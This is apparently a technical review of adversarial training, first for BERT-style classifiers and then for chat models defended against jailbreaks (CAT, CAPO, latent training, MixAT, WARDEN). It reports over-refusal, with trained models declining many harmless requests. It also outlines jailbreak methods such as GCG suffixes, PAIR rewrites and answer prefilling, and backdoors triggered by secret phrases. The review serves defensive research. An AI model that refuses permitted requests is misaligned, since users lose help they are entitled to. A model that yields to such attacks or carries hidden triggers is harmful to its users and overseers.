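FreeLB's results vary greatly between tests. On the matched part of MNLI, it scored 31.6, while ordinary RoBERTa scored 50.8. On AdvSQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to passages, it scored 64.9, while ordinary RoBERTa scored 35.1. The AdvSQuAD set used here has only 57 texts, and the correct label for all of them is "not answered", so a model that leans towards that label would score well without being more robust.

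*InfoBERT* (2020) reported that FreeLB improves robustness by a large margin and built its own method on it. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on InfoBERT, later found almost no overall gain from FreeLB and a loss from InfoBERT.

Changing the pre-trained model made more difference than any of these methods. DeBERTa-large scored 60.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. DeBERTa had some advantage because the texts had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, but ELECTRA-large had the same advantage and scored only 41.7.

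The selection also puts ordinary RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because the texts had already fooled models trained the same way. As with ANLI, the scores don't measure accuracy under attack.

### Flooding-X: robustness without perturbations

Flooding changes the training objective instead of the input. It replaces the average loss J on a batch with

$$\tilde J=|J-b|+b$$

where b is a chosen level, called the flood level. When J is above b, training lowers the loss as usual. When J is below b, the gradient changes sign and training raises the loss again, so the model never fits the training data perfectly.

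Liu and colleagues explain why this might make a model more robust. Suppose one step with learning rate τ lowers the loss and the next raises it. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the two steps together give approximately

$$\theta_{n+1}\approx\theta_{n-1}-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2$$

The weights therefore move towards regions where the gradient is small and the loss is flat. The derivation uses the same loss function for both steps, although the steps use different batches. It also concerns changes to the weights, while an attacker changes the input. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings and found that the loss changed most smoothly for the flooded model. Random noise is a much weaker test than searching for the direction that raises the loss most.

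The method is sensitive to b. Flooding-X narrows the choice by checking whether different batches still benefit from the same updates. A gradient descent step of size τ on one batch changes another batch's loss by about −τ g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two batches' gradients. When g₁·g₂ becomes negative on average, a step on one batch tends to raise the loss on others. Liu and colleagues treat this as the start of overfitting and choose b from the training loss at that point.

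They compared the methods on BERT-base after ten epochs. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger.

| Training | IMDB | AGNEWS | SST-2 | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| FreeLB | 36.2 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| PGD | 33.3 | 42.7 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 11.0 |
| TAVAT | 34.9 | 39.8 | 25.8 | | |
| InfoBERT | 32.7 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
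| Flooding-X | 45.0 | 44.0 | 38.1 | 27.9 | 20.5 |

Flooding-X did better than FreeLB on all five datasets and took about a quarter of the time. Only PGD scored higher than Flooding-X, and only on QNLI. Flooding-X's clean accuracy was at least as high as ordinary training's on every dataset.

Part of the lead may come from training for ten epochs, which gives the other models plenty of time to overfit, the problem that flooding prevents. In the later SST-2 experiment described in the section on FAT, flooding alone gave almost no benefit. The table also omits FreeLB++, so these results apply only to shorter searches.

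### A2T: real word substitutions at lower cost

Adversarial training with real words avoids a problem with perturbed embeddings, which may not correspond to any possible text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reduces the computation this training needs by using an attack called A2T ("attacking to training").

A2T ranks all the words in a text in one pass, by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. A2T looks up synonyms in a precomputed list and checks the sentence's meaning with a small model that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Generating new adversarial examples for more than a fifth of the training set in each epoch didn't make the model more robust. TextAttack's *Making Vanilla Adversarial Training of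 NLP Models Feasible!* notes that the attack is available in a public software library.

The benefit varied between datasets. Training BERT with A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB and from 97.5% to 92.2% on SNLI. On MR, a set of short film reviews, the rate barely changed (91.6% to 90.6%), and on Yelp reviews it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. The success rate of an attack based on particle swarm optimisation fell further on IMDB than TextFooler's did, from 43.8% to 16.5%.

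### A direct comparison of words and embeddings

Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with A2T, back-translation and two embedding-space methods. Back-translation translates each training text into another language and back, and adds the result to the training data. One embedding-space method was PGD with an added clean loss, and the other used a smoothness penalty like SMART's.

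The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. The attack columns show the average success rate across four word-substitution attacks, so lower is better.

| Training | Time, MR | Time, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR | Clean accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| PGD | 1.8 | 2.0 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 |
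| Smoothness penalty | 1.7 | 2.1 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 93.2 |
| A2T | 11.7 | 20.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| Back-translation | 1.7 | 2.7 | 56.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings improves clean accuracy and changing words improves robustness. Their evidence for the conclusion about robustness is limited because they restricted the embedding perturbations to a Euclidean length of 0.003, about the length of R3F's noise.

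Their own simplified model shows how little such a perturbation should do. For a linear regression with one input and a fixed perturbation δ, the smoothness penalty changes the estimated slope to

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

If the inputs have size 1 and δ is 0.003, the slope shrinks by less than 0.001%. Yet PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 94.7% and lowered the A2T attack's from 59.5% to 43.0%. Changes this large probably have other causes as well, such as differences between training runs.

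The reported training time is also only twice that of ordinary training, although three ascent steps plus training on the clean and perturbed texts should take four to five times as long. The paper's text describes only one additional backward pass, so the search may have used fewer steps than stated.

The results for A2T conflict with those in its original paper. Here A2T raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB to 86.5% and lowered clean accuracy. Back-translation was the best choice on IMDB and took about an eighth of A2T's training time.

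The published tables of *Adversarial GLUE*, *Flooding-X*, Altinisik and colleagues and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* all omit R3F, and the R3F paper tests only ordinary accuracy. The closest evidence is the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which noise improved results on deliberately misleading texts by less than half as much as a search did.

### FreeLB in two systems from 2026

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* uses FreeLB as a baseline for defending Llama-3-8B. The attacks combine misspellings with synonym swaps. FEVER tests fact-checking, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and CSQA and SIQA test common sense.

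| Accuracy | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean | 51.8 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.6 |
| FreeLB, clean | 76.3 | 46.8 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| No defence, attacked | 24.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| FreeLB, attacked | 67.3 | 43.8 | 22.1 | 65.0 |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy on every dataset, but it raised accuracy under attack on only two and lowered it on two others. The researchers attribute the mixed results under attack to the difference between continuous perturbations in training and attacks on real tokens. The perturbation radii may also have contributed, since they kept the range Zhu and colleagues chose for much smaller models.

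Some of the figures are doubtful. The undefended model scores higher on HotpotQA under attack than without one. The clean gains of 25 and 30 points on FEVER and SIQA are also far larger than FreeLB's gains elsewhere.

The paper's own system combines three defences and can refuse to answer. Its best version refused 81% of attacked FEVER questions and scored 89.4% on the rest, so it answered only about 17% of all the attacked questions correctly. A fairer comparison with FreeLB is a simpler defence that never refuses and removes the strongest shared direction from each text's internal vectors. It scored between 70.5% and 76.3% under attack on the four datasets, higher than FreeLB on each.

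Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) tried FreeLB in a logical reasoning competition, described in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Their model had to judge whether a conclusion, even an implausible one, follows from its premises, and to ignore irrelevant premises. They compared FreeLB with a KL penalty on differences between the model's answers to a simple argument and a more complicated wording of it.

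The version with FreeLB also used squared error to penalise differences between the two wordings. Both versions reached 99.47% accuracy and a ranking score of 57.53, while squared error without FreeLB reached 97.89% accuracy. These percentages fit a test set of 190 arguments, so FreeLB added about three correct answers. Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB because it needs several passes per input. Their larger model, trained with the KL penalty, got every answer right.

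This competition didn't include an adversary. Unlike FreeLB, the penalty also needs pairs of texts with the same meaning, which the team could generate by rule.

### A worked budget

Fine-tuning BERT on IMDB for ten epochs takes about three hours at the 1,059 seconds per epoch that Liu and colleagues measured. A team that can train for two, four or thirty times as long has roughly 6, 12 or 88 hours. Label smoothing and flooding add almost nothing to the training time, so it makes sense to try them first, however much time is available.

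With twice the compute of ordinary training, FreeLB-2 and R-Drop are options for improving clean accuracy, and both have published gains on GLUE. R3F needs as much compute as either, so compute is no reason to prefer it. For defence against word substitution, ten epochs of FAT take exactly twice the compute of ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 24.5% to 37.8%. Back-translation also has good results on IMDB, but it takes 2.7 times as long as ordinary training, which is slightly over the limit.

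Four times the compute is enough to run SMART or FreeLB with about four passes. SMART makes sense for clean accuracy on a small dataset, where its reported gains are largest. FreeLB improved security on IMDB by an average of only 5 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. Twenty epochs of FAT take the same compute, and its scores of 37.8% after 10 epochs and 70.8% after 30 suggest a larger gain.

A team with 30 times the compute of ordinary training could run ten epochs of FreeLB++ with 30 steps. Li and colleagues used only ten steps on IMDB, which takes 10 times the compute of ordinary training. FAT's full 30 epochs take 6 times. The team could train both the ten-step FreeLB++ model and the FAT model with 16 times the ordinary compute and have nearly half of its compute left. A2T would take 20 times the ordinary compute by Altinisik and colleagues' timings, and the evidence for it is mixed.

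The rest of the budget should go to testing. Attacking 1,000 reviews with TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, about as long as 1.6 ordinary training runs, although the two timings come from different hardware. If other attacks take as long, testing both models with three attacks would add about ten units, for a total of 26. At least one attack should use the model's gradients, because FAT protected BERT less well against an attack of that kind than against TextFooler.

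## Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Developers usually train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help. Attackers get around the refusals by rewording a request or adding text to it. Developers can train the model on such prompts, but searching for them takes so much computation that researchers went back to perturbing embeddings, as they had with BERT.

R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains a model against suffixes, strings of tokens added to the end of a request. At every step, the search for a better suffix runs the model on hundreds of candidates. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes in R2D2 for each harmful request in a batch. Their own search takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which requires 10 forward and 10 backward passes.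 If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, their search uses about 1/86 as much computation as R2D2's.

Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 708 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO. This is partly because R2D2 trained for longer, processing about 64,000 harmful requests, compared with 23,000 for CAPO and 6,000 for CAT, counting repeats.

### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

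For a classifier, any wrong label counts as an error, so FreeLB's perturbation only has to raise the loss on the correct one. A chat model can fail to refuse in countless ways, and many of them, such as writing nonsense, do no harm. The perturbation in CAT therefore aims at one particular harmful answer. For a harmful request with embeddings X and a harmful answer ŷ, CAT searches for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)$$

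where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer. With y as the refusal, it then trains the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid X_u)\big]$$

The term with y, called the toward loss, makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the term with ŷ, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations (X_u, y_u), which keeps the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues use seven harmless examples for each harmful one.

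The radius limits the perturbation of each token separately, while FreeLB's limits the perturbation of the whole text. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, using 0.05 or 0.075 for models with 7 billion parameters. If these numbers are fractions of that length, the perturbation can reach 5% to 7.5% of the input's size, compared with roughly 2% in the 2016 work on film reviews. For CAT on two smaller models, the paper gives a radius of 0.1 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix.

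Each of the ten steps moves every entry of δ by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. CAT computes the weight gradient only at the final perturbation, as PGD does.

FreeLB's averaging of weight gradients over all the search steps would be harder to justify here. The search runs the model only on the harmful answer, so it can provide weight gradients for the away loss but not for the toward loss. Adding these gradients would make harmful answers less likely without training the model to refuse instead.

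The away loss is also the more troublesome of the two, because it has no lower limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training, after which the models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off each loss L′ once it falls below a cut-off c:

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'>c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'\le c\end{cases}$$

The usual cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If the losses are averages over tokens, training nearly stops pushing once a typical token has a probability of 61% in the refusal and 0.7% in the harmful answer. (The paper prints the formula with the two cases swapped, which would switch off a loss while it was still high. Its appendix describes clamping low values.)

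R2D2 instead minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. The gradient of this loss shrinks by itself as p approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model trained with this loss that was both robust and useful, but another group used it successfully in latent adversarial training.

### CAPO's fixed target

CAPO, or continuous adversarial preference optimisation, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀, and minimises

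$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)}{f_0(y\mid X)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)}{f_0(\hat y\mid X)}$$

The quantity h compares the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer for the trained model under attack with the same odds for the original model without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss grows again if h exceeds the target, which discourages further movement towards refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues leave the frozen original model's input unperturbed because perturbing it made training unstable.

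### Tests of CAT and CAPO

The table gives results from 2024. GCG is the suffix search that R2D2 uses in training, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The GCG and PAIR columns give the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench is a test of open-ended answers, scored out of 10. The harmless requests are worded like the harmful ones.

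| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 38.9 | 5.8 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3 | 4.6 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4 | 8.1 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3 | 7.4 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
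| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3 | 6.7 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7 | 5.8 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 60.3 | 7.3 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7 | 5.5 | 99 | 5 | 10 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 0 | 60 |

Each attack used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points and the standard error can reach 8 points. CAT still clearly protected the models against GCG, even though a GCG suffix adds new rows to X, which no perturbation in the ball can do. Protection against PAIR was less consistent, perhaps because PAIR can replace every word of the original request, while a GCG suffix leaves the request in place.

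Xhonneux and colleagues describe Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO as 100% robust to the attacks they ran, but in the same table, an attack that fills the prompt with examples succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

The gains depend on the perturbations. Training Gemma with CAPO but without perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points, or one request. Training with perturbations from the ten-step search lowered it by 52.5 points, and using a single step of length ε lowered it by 62.5. The single step takes about a quarter as many passes, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step search.

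The main text says that a larger radius made Gemma more robust and less useful, but the appendix describes the opposite. As the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG became more effective and the MMLU score rose from 0 to about 39%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, and suggest using the faster embedding attack to estimate robustness. But a correlation of that size with their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. An embedding attack of unlimited size broke every model, so this training would not stop someone who can edit the embeddings directly.

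### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. They argue that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so perturbing those layers may help remove the source of a harmful behaviour instead of blocking one way of triggering it. They say their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

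The search minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid H+\delta)-\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid H+\delta)\big)$$

where H stands for the hidden states. Training then minimises the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a term that protects ordinary answers. For Llama-2-7B, the perturbations enter at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own radius, and only at the tokens of the request. Sheshadri and colleagues found that several layers usually worked better than one.

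They finish the search before updating the weights, so they don't merge gradients across steps either. Merging would be easier here than in CAT because this search already runs the model on both answers.

On Llama-2-7B, embedding-space training alone lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 15.2% to 1.7%, compared with 2.9% for R2D2. Adding hidden-state perturbations lowered the average further, though it was already low. These figures depend heavily on the automated judge. With a second judge that more readily counts answers as harmful, the averages were 43.0% before training, 7.2% after embedding-space training and 9.0% for R2D2.

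On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with training on refusals, and to 1.8% with both embedding and hidden-state perturbations. Using both lowered MMLU from 63.9% to 61.3% and barely changed compliance with harmless requests. The test didn't include embedding perturbations alone, so it doesn't show how much the hidden-state perturbations added. Training with both took nine times as many passes as training on refusals, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

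Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted search, which only makes the refusal less likely. It did about as well against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and attacks that write the start of the answer for the model.

They used the same method on models with backdoors, which behave harmfully when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Without knowing the phrase, they trained one model to a safety score of 2.7 on prompts containing it, compared with −8.7 after ordinary preference training. The method also made it somewhat harder to restore dangerous knowledge that training had removed. Repeated training on two examples recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% when the knowledge had been removed without latent perturbations.

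### MixAT: perturbing paraphrases

CAT's weakness against rewording suggests moving the ball to a different place. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, first have a language model write persuasive paraphrases of each harmful request, then search for a perturbation around a paraphrase. With R(x) as the set of paraphrases of request x, the allowed inputs are

$$\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

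where E looks up the embeddings. Half of the batches use paraphrases and the other half the plain requests. The losses are the same as in CAT, again with weight updates only at the final perturbation.

They tested each model with seven kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests, and counted the model as failing on a request if any of the attacks worked. The table shows this worst-case success rate and the separate rates for two of the attacks. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests that test for excessive refusal.

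| Model | Training | Worst case | GCG | PAIR | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100 | 85 | 97.5 | 56.2 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 56.1 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 67.5 | 12.5 | 55 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 55 | 15 | 56.4 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15 | 12.5 | 0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 90 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 98.0 |
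| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5 | 7.5 | 70 | 58.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent training | 40 | 0 | 20 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrases only | 70 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 60.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 59.1 | 40.0 |

Training on paraphrases and training on perturbations complement each other, since the first protects mostly against rewriting attacks and the second mostly against suffix attacks. MixAT's worst-case lead is large, even allowing for a test of only 40 requests. A variant that trained on paraphrases and perturbations in separate batches scored 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3. Perturbing the paraphrases therefore seems to help, but MixAT's advantage over this variant is only three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama-3.

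Adding some GCG suffixes to training lowered the worst case to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama-3. It also raised Zephyr's training time from about 2 hours to 16.

MixAT took 4 hours and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on the same two graphics cards. But MixAT ran for 300 steps and CAT for 760, so each MixAT step took about 50% longer.

Fresh attacks matter as well. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the worst case rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. (Their text gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr and their main table 15%.)

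### Robustness and over-refusal

The main drawback of this training is that the models refuse many harmless requests, which is barely reflected in their MMLU scores. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the original models answered at least 98% of the XSTest requests. After CAT, four models answered between 42% and 52%. After MixAT, Zephyr answered 74%, and the other three, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, answered between 40% and 47%.

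Xhonneux and colleagues explain that knowledge tests like MMLU miss this because their standard versions omit the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message), and without it a model may not refuse at all. When the researchers asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained with CAT refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

The wording of the training data also causes refusals. Most harmful requests in the standard datasets are commands, and a model can learn to refuse commands. The R2D2 model refused both a request for a story and a dangerous request when they were phrased as commands, but complied with both when asked politely.

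More robust models don't always refuse more. On Zephyr, MixAT did better than both CAT and R2D2 on worst-case robustness and on XSTest. On Llama-3, however, the model trained with MixAT was more robust than the one trained with latent training, but it answered 40% of the XSTest requests, compared with 63.6%.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. Dékány and colleagues trained with LoRA and then multiplied the added matrices by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Factors from 0.5 to 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 caused many more refusals.

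### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

CAT works against adversarial suffixes even though no suffix lies in the ball of perturbations it trains on. To explain why, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse a much simpler model that they can treat mathematically.

In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt. In Fu and Wang's setting, the prompt contains N examples of a linear relationship, y = w·x, and a new x for which the model must predict y. The model is a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step. An embedding matrix W first turns each x into Wx. Training perturbs each embedded example by up to ε. At test time, the attack changes each of the last M examples by up to ρ before they are embedded, as a stand-in for an adversarial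 suffix.

They prove that the error under attack satisfies

$$\text{risk}\le O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of the trained W. The bound falls as ε grows, which Fu and Wang take as the reason why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

The proof needs several simplifications. It minimises an upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself, starts from a special set of weights and requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. The singular values may also change with ε, in which case a larger radius would not necessarily lower the bound.

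A more serious problem is the constant term, which is at least as large as the error of a model that always predicts zero. The bound therefore can't show that the trained model does better than such a model. Fu and Wang drop the term that measures how well the predictions match the correct answers in the derivation, and the remaining terms favour small predictions.

A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. If x has variance 1 and the prompt contains many examples, their formula for the trained model gives

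$$\hat y\approx\frac{W^2}{W^2+\epsilon^2}\,y$$

With W = 1, the model predicts 80% of the correct value at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. A larger radius makes the model harder to mislead partly because the model responds less to any example. The closest parallel would be a chat model that resists attacks by refusing more often.

### ER-CAT on six models

The bound is smaller when W has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix towards their mean:

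$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

The tests of embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT) used 100 harmful requests and five answers to each attack prompt. Four of the six attacks search for suffixes, one uses a human-written prompt, and one is PAIR. The table gives the average success rate across the six attacks. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, the comparison used for NEFTune, and is corrected for answer length.

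| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

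Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between usefulness and robustness than CAT, but it doesn't improve both for any of the models. Compared with CAT, it makes Vicuna and Mistral more useful, Llama-2 and Qwen more robust, and Llama-3.1 and Gemma worse on both measures, though Gemma only slightly.

ER-CAT also differs from CAT in the weight of the adversarial loss, which is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The lower weight could by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness, and the comparison does not include CAT with a weight of 0.1 to test this.

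Changing the penalty's weight β from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser cancels the change by rescaling the gradients. But the optimiser rescales the combined gradient, so it would cancel a change in β only if the penalty already dominated the updates to the embedding matrix.

They also varied the radius from 0 to 0.1. On Vicuna, CAT's win rate fell quickly as the radius grew, while ER-CAT's fell less at similar robustness. On Qwen, CAT was again more sensitive to the radius. The lower adversarial weight may also partly explain this difference.

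The average success rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts on Vicuna with CAT, but 31% of the requests got at least one harmful answer out of five. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

### Giving hard requests more weight

CAT averages its adversarial loss over the batch, so a few requests on which the attack works well can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give such requests more weight. For B harmful requests with losses L_i, their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

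$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

This is the largest weighted average of the losses, minus a small penalty for unequal weights, when the weights stay within a KL divergence of r from equal weights. The parameter κ controls the penalty. Each request's weight is proportional to e^{L_i/(λ+κ)}. For three requests with losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 79% of the weight if λ + κ is 1, and 38% if it is 10.

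One version of WARDEN learns λ along with the model, and another solves for the best λ in every batch. With r = 0.1 and eight harmful requests in a batch, the second version can give a single request at most about 29% of the weight, compared with 12.5% under equal weighting. WARDEN doesn't change the search for perturbations, and the gradients for the model's parameters still come only from the final perturbation.

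The table shows the version that solves for λ. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN.

| Model | Base method | Attack success | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
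| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where attack success halved and the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests. On Zephyr with CAPO, WARDEN made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests, so much of its extra robustness may come from over-refusal. WARDEN with a learned λ had the same problem on Llama-3 with CAT, where attack success fell to zero but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

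When added to MixAT, the version with a learned λ lowered attack success from 1.3% to 0% on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama-3. These differences come from very few requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also chose r and κ separately for each model but kept the published settings for the base methods. They did not test PAIR, the attack against which CAT did worst in Dékány and colleagues' tests.

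On Mistral with CAPO, attack success depended on the amount of reweighting. It was lowest at about r = 0.1 and rose at higher values. With λ fixed at 5, attack success was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. The experiments kept the embedding radius and the number of ascent steps fixed.

### What carries over from classifiers

A short search for a perturbation seems to be enough in both settings. With CAPO, one step protected Gemma about as well as ten, and with FAT, one step nearly matched PGD on BERT. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested one-step CAPO on only one model with one attack, which is too little to rule out the sudden collapse of robustness that single-step training can cause in image classifiers.

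Text-based examples and embedding perturbations also work well together in both BERT and chat models. Geometry-aware training improved BERT by searching for perturbations around sentences with substituted words, and MixAT does the same with paraphrases. The BERT method created its sentences once, before training, but MixAT lost much of its advantage when it used attacks prepared in advance.

The gains on ordinary text don't carry over to CAT. FreeLB perturbs examples of the task the model is learning, which can act as a regulariser. CAT perturbs only harmful requests and leaves harmless conversations unchanged, so its perturbations don't train the model to give better ordinary answers. NEFTune, which adds noise to ordinary instructions, improved chat models' scores.

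The benefit may also be specific to the kind of attack, since embedding attacks brought no gain in the SecPO experiments on prompt injection.

The experiments also do not show how much of the protection depends on searching for perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues compared training with their perturbations to training with none, but not to training with random noise of the same size. In Cheng and colleagues' classifiers, random noise generally helped less than a search. Running CAT with random perturbations would take about a sixth as many passes per harmful request.
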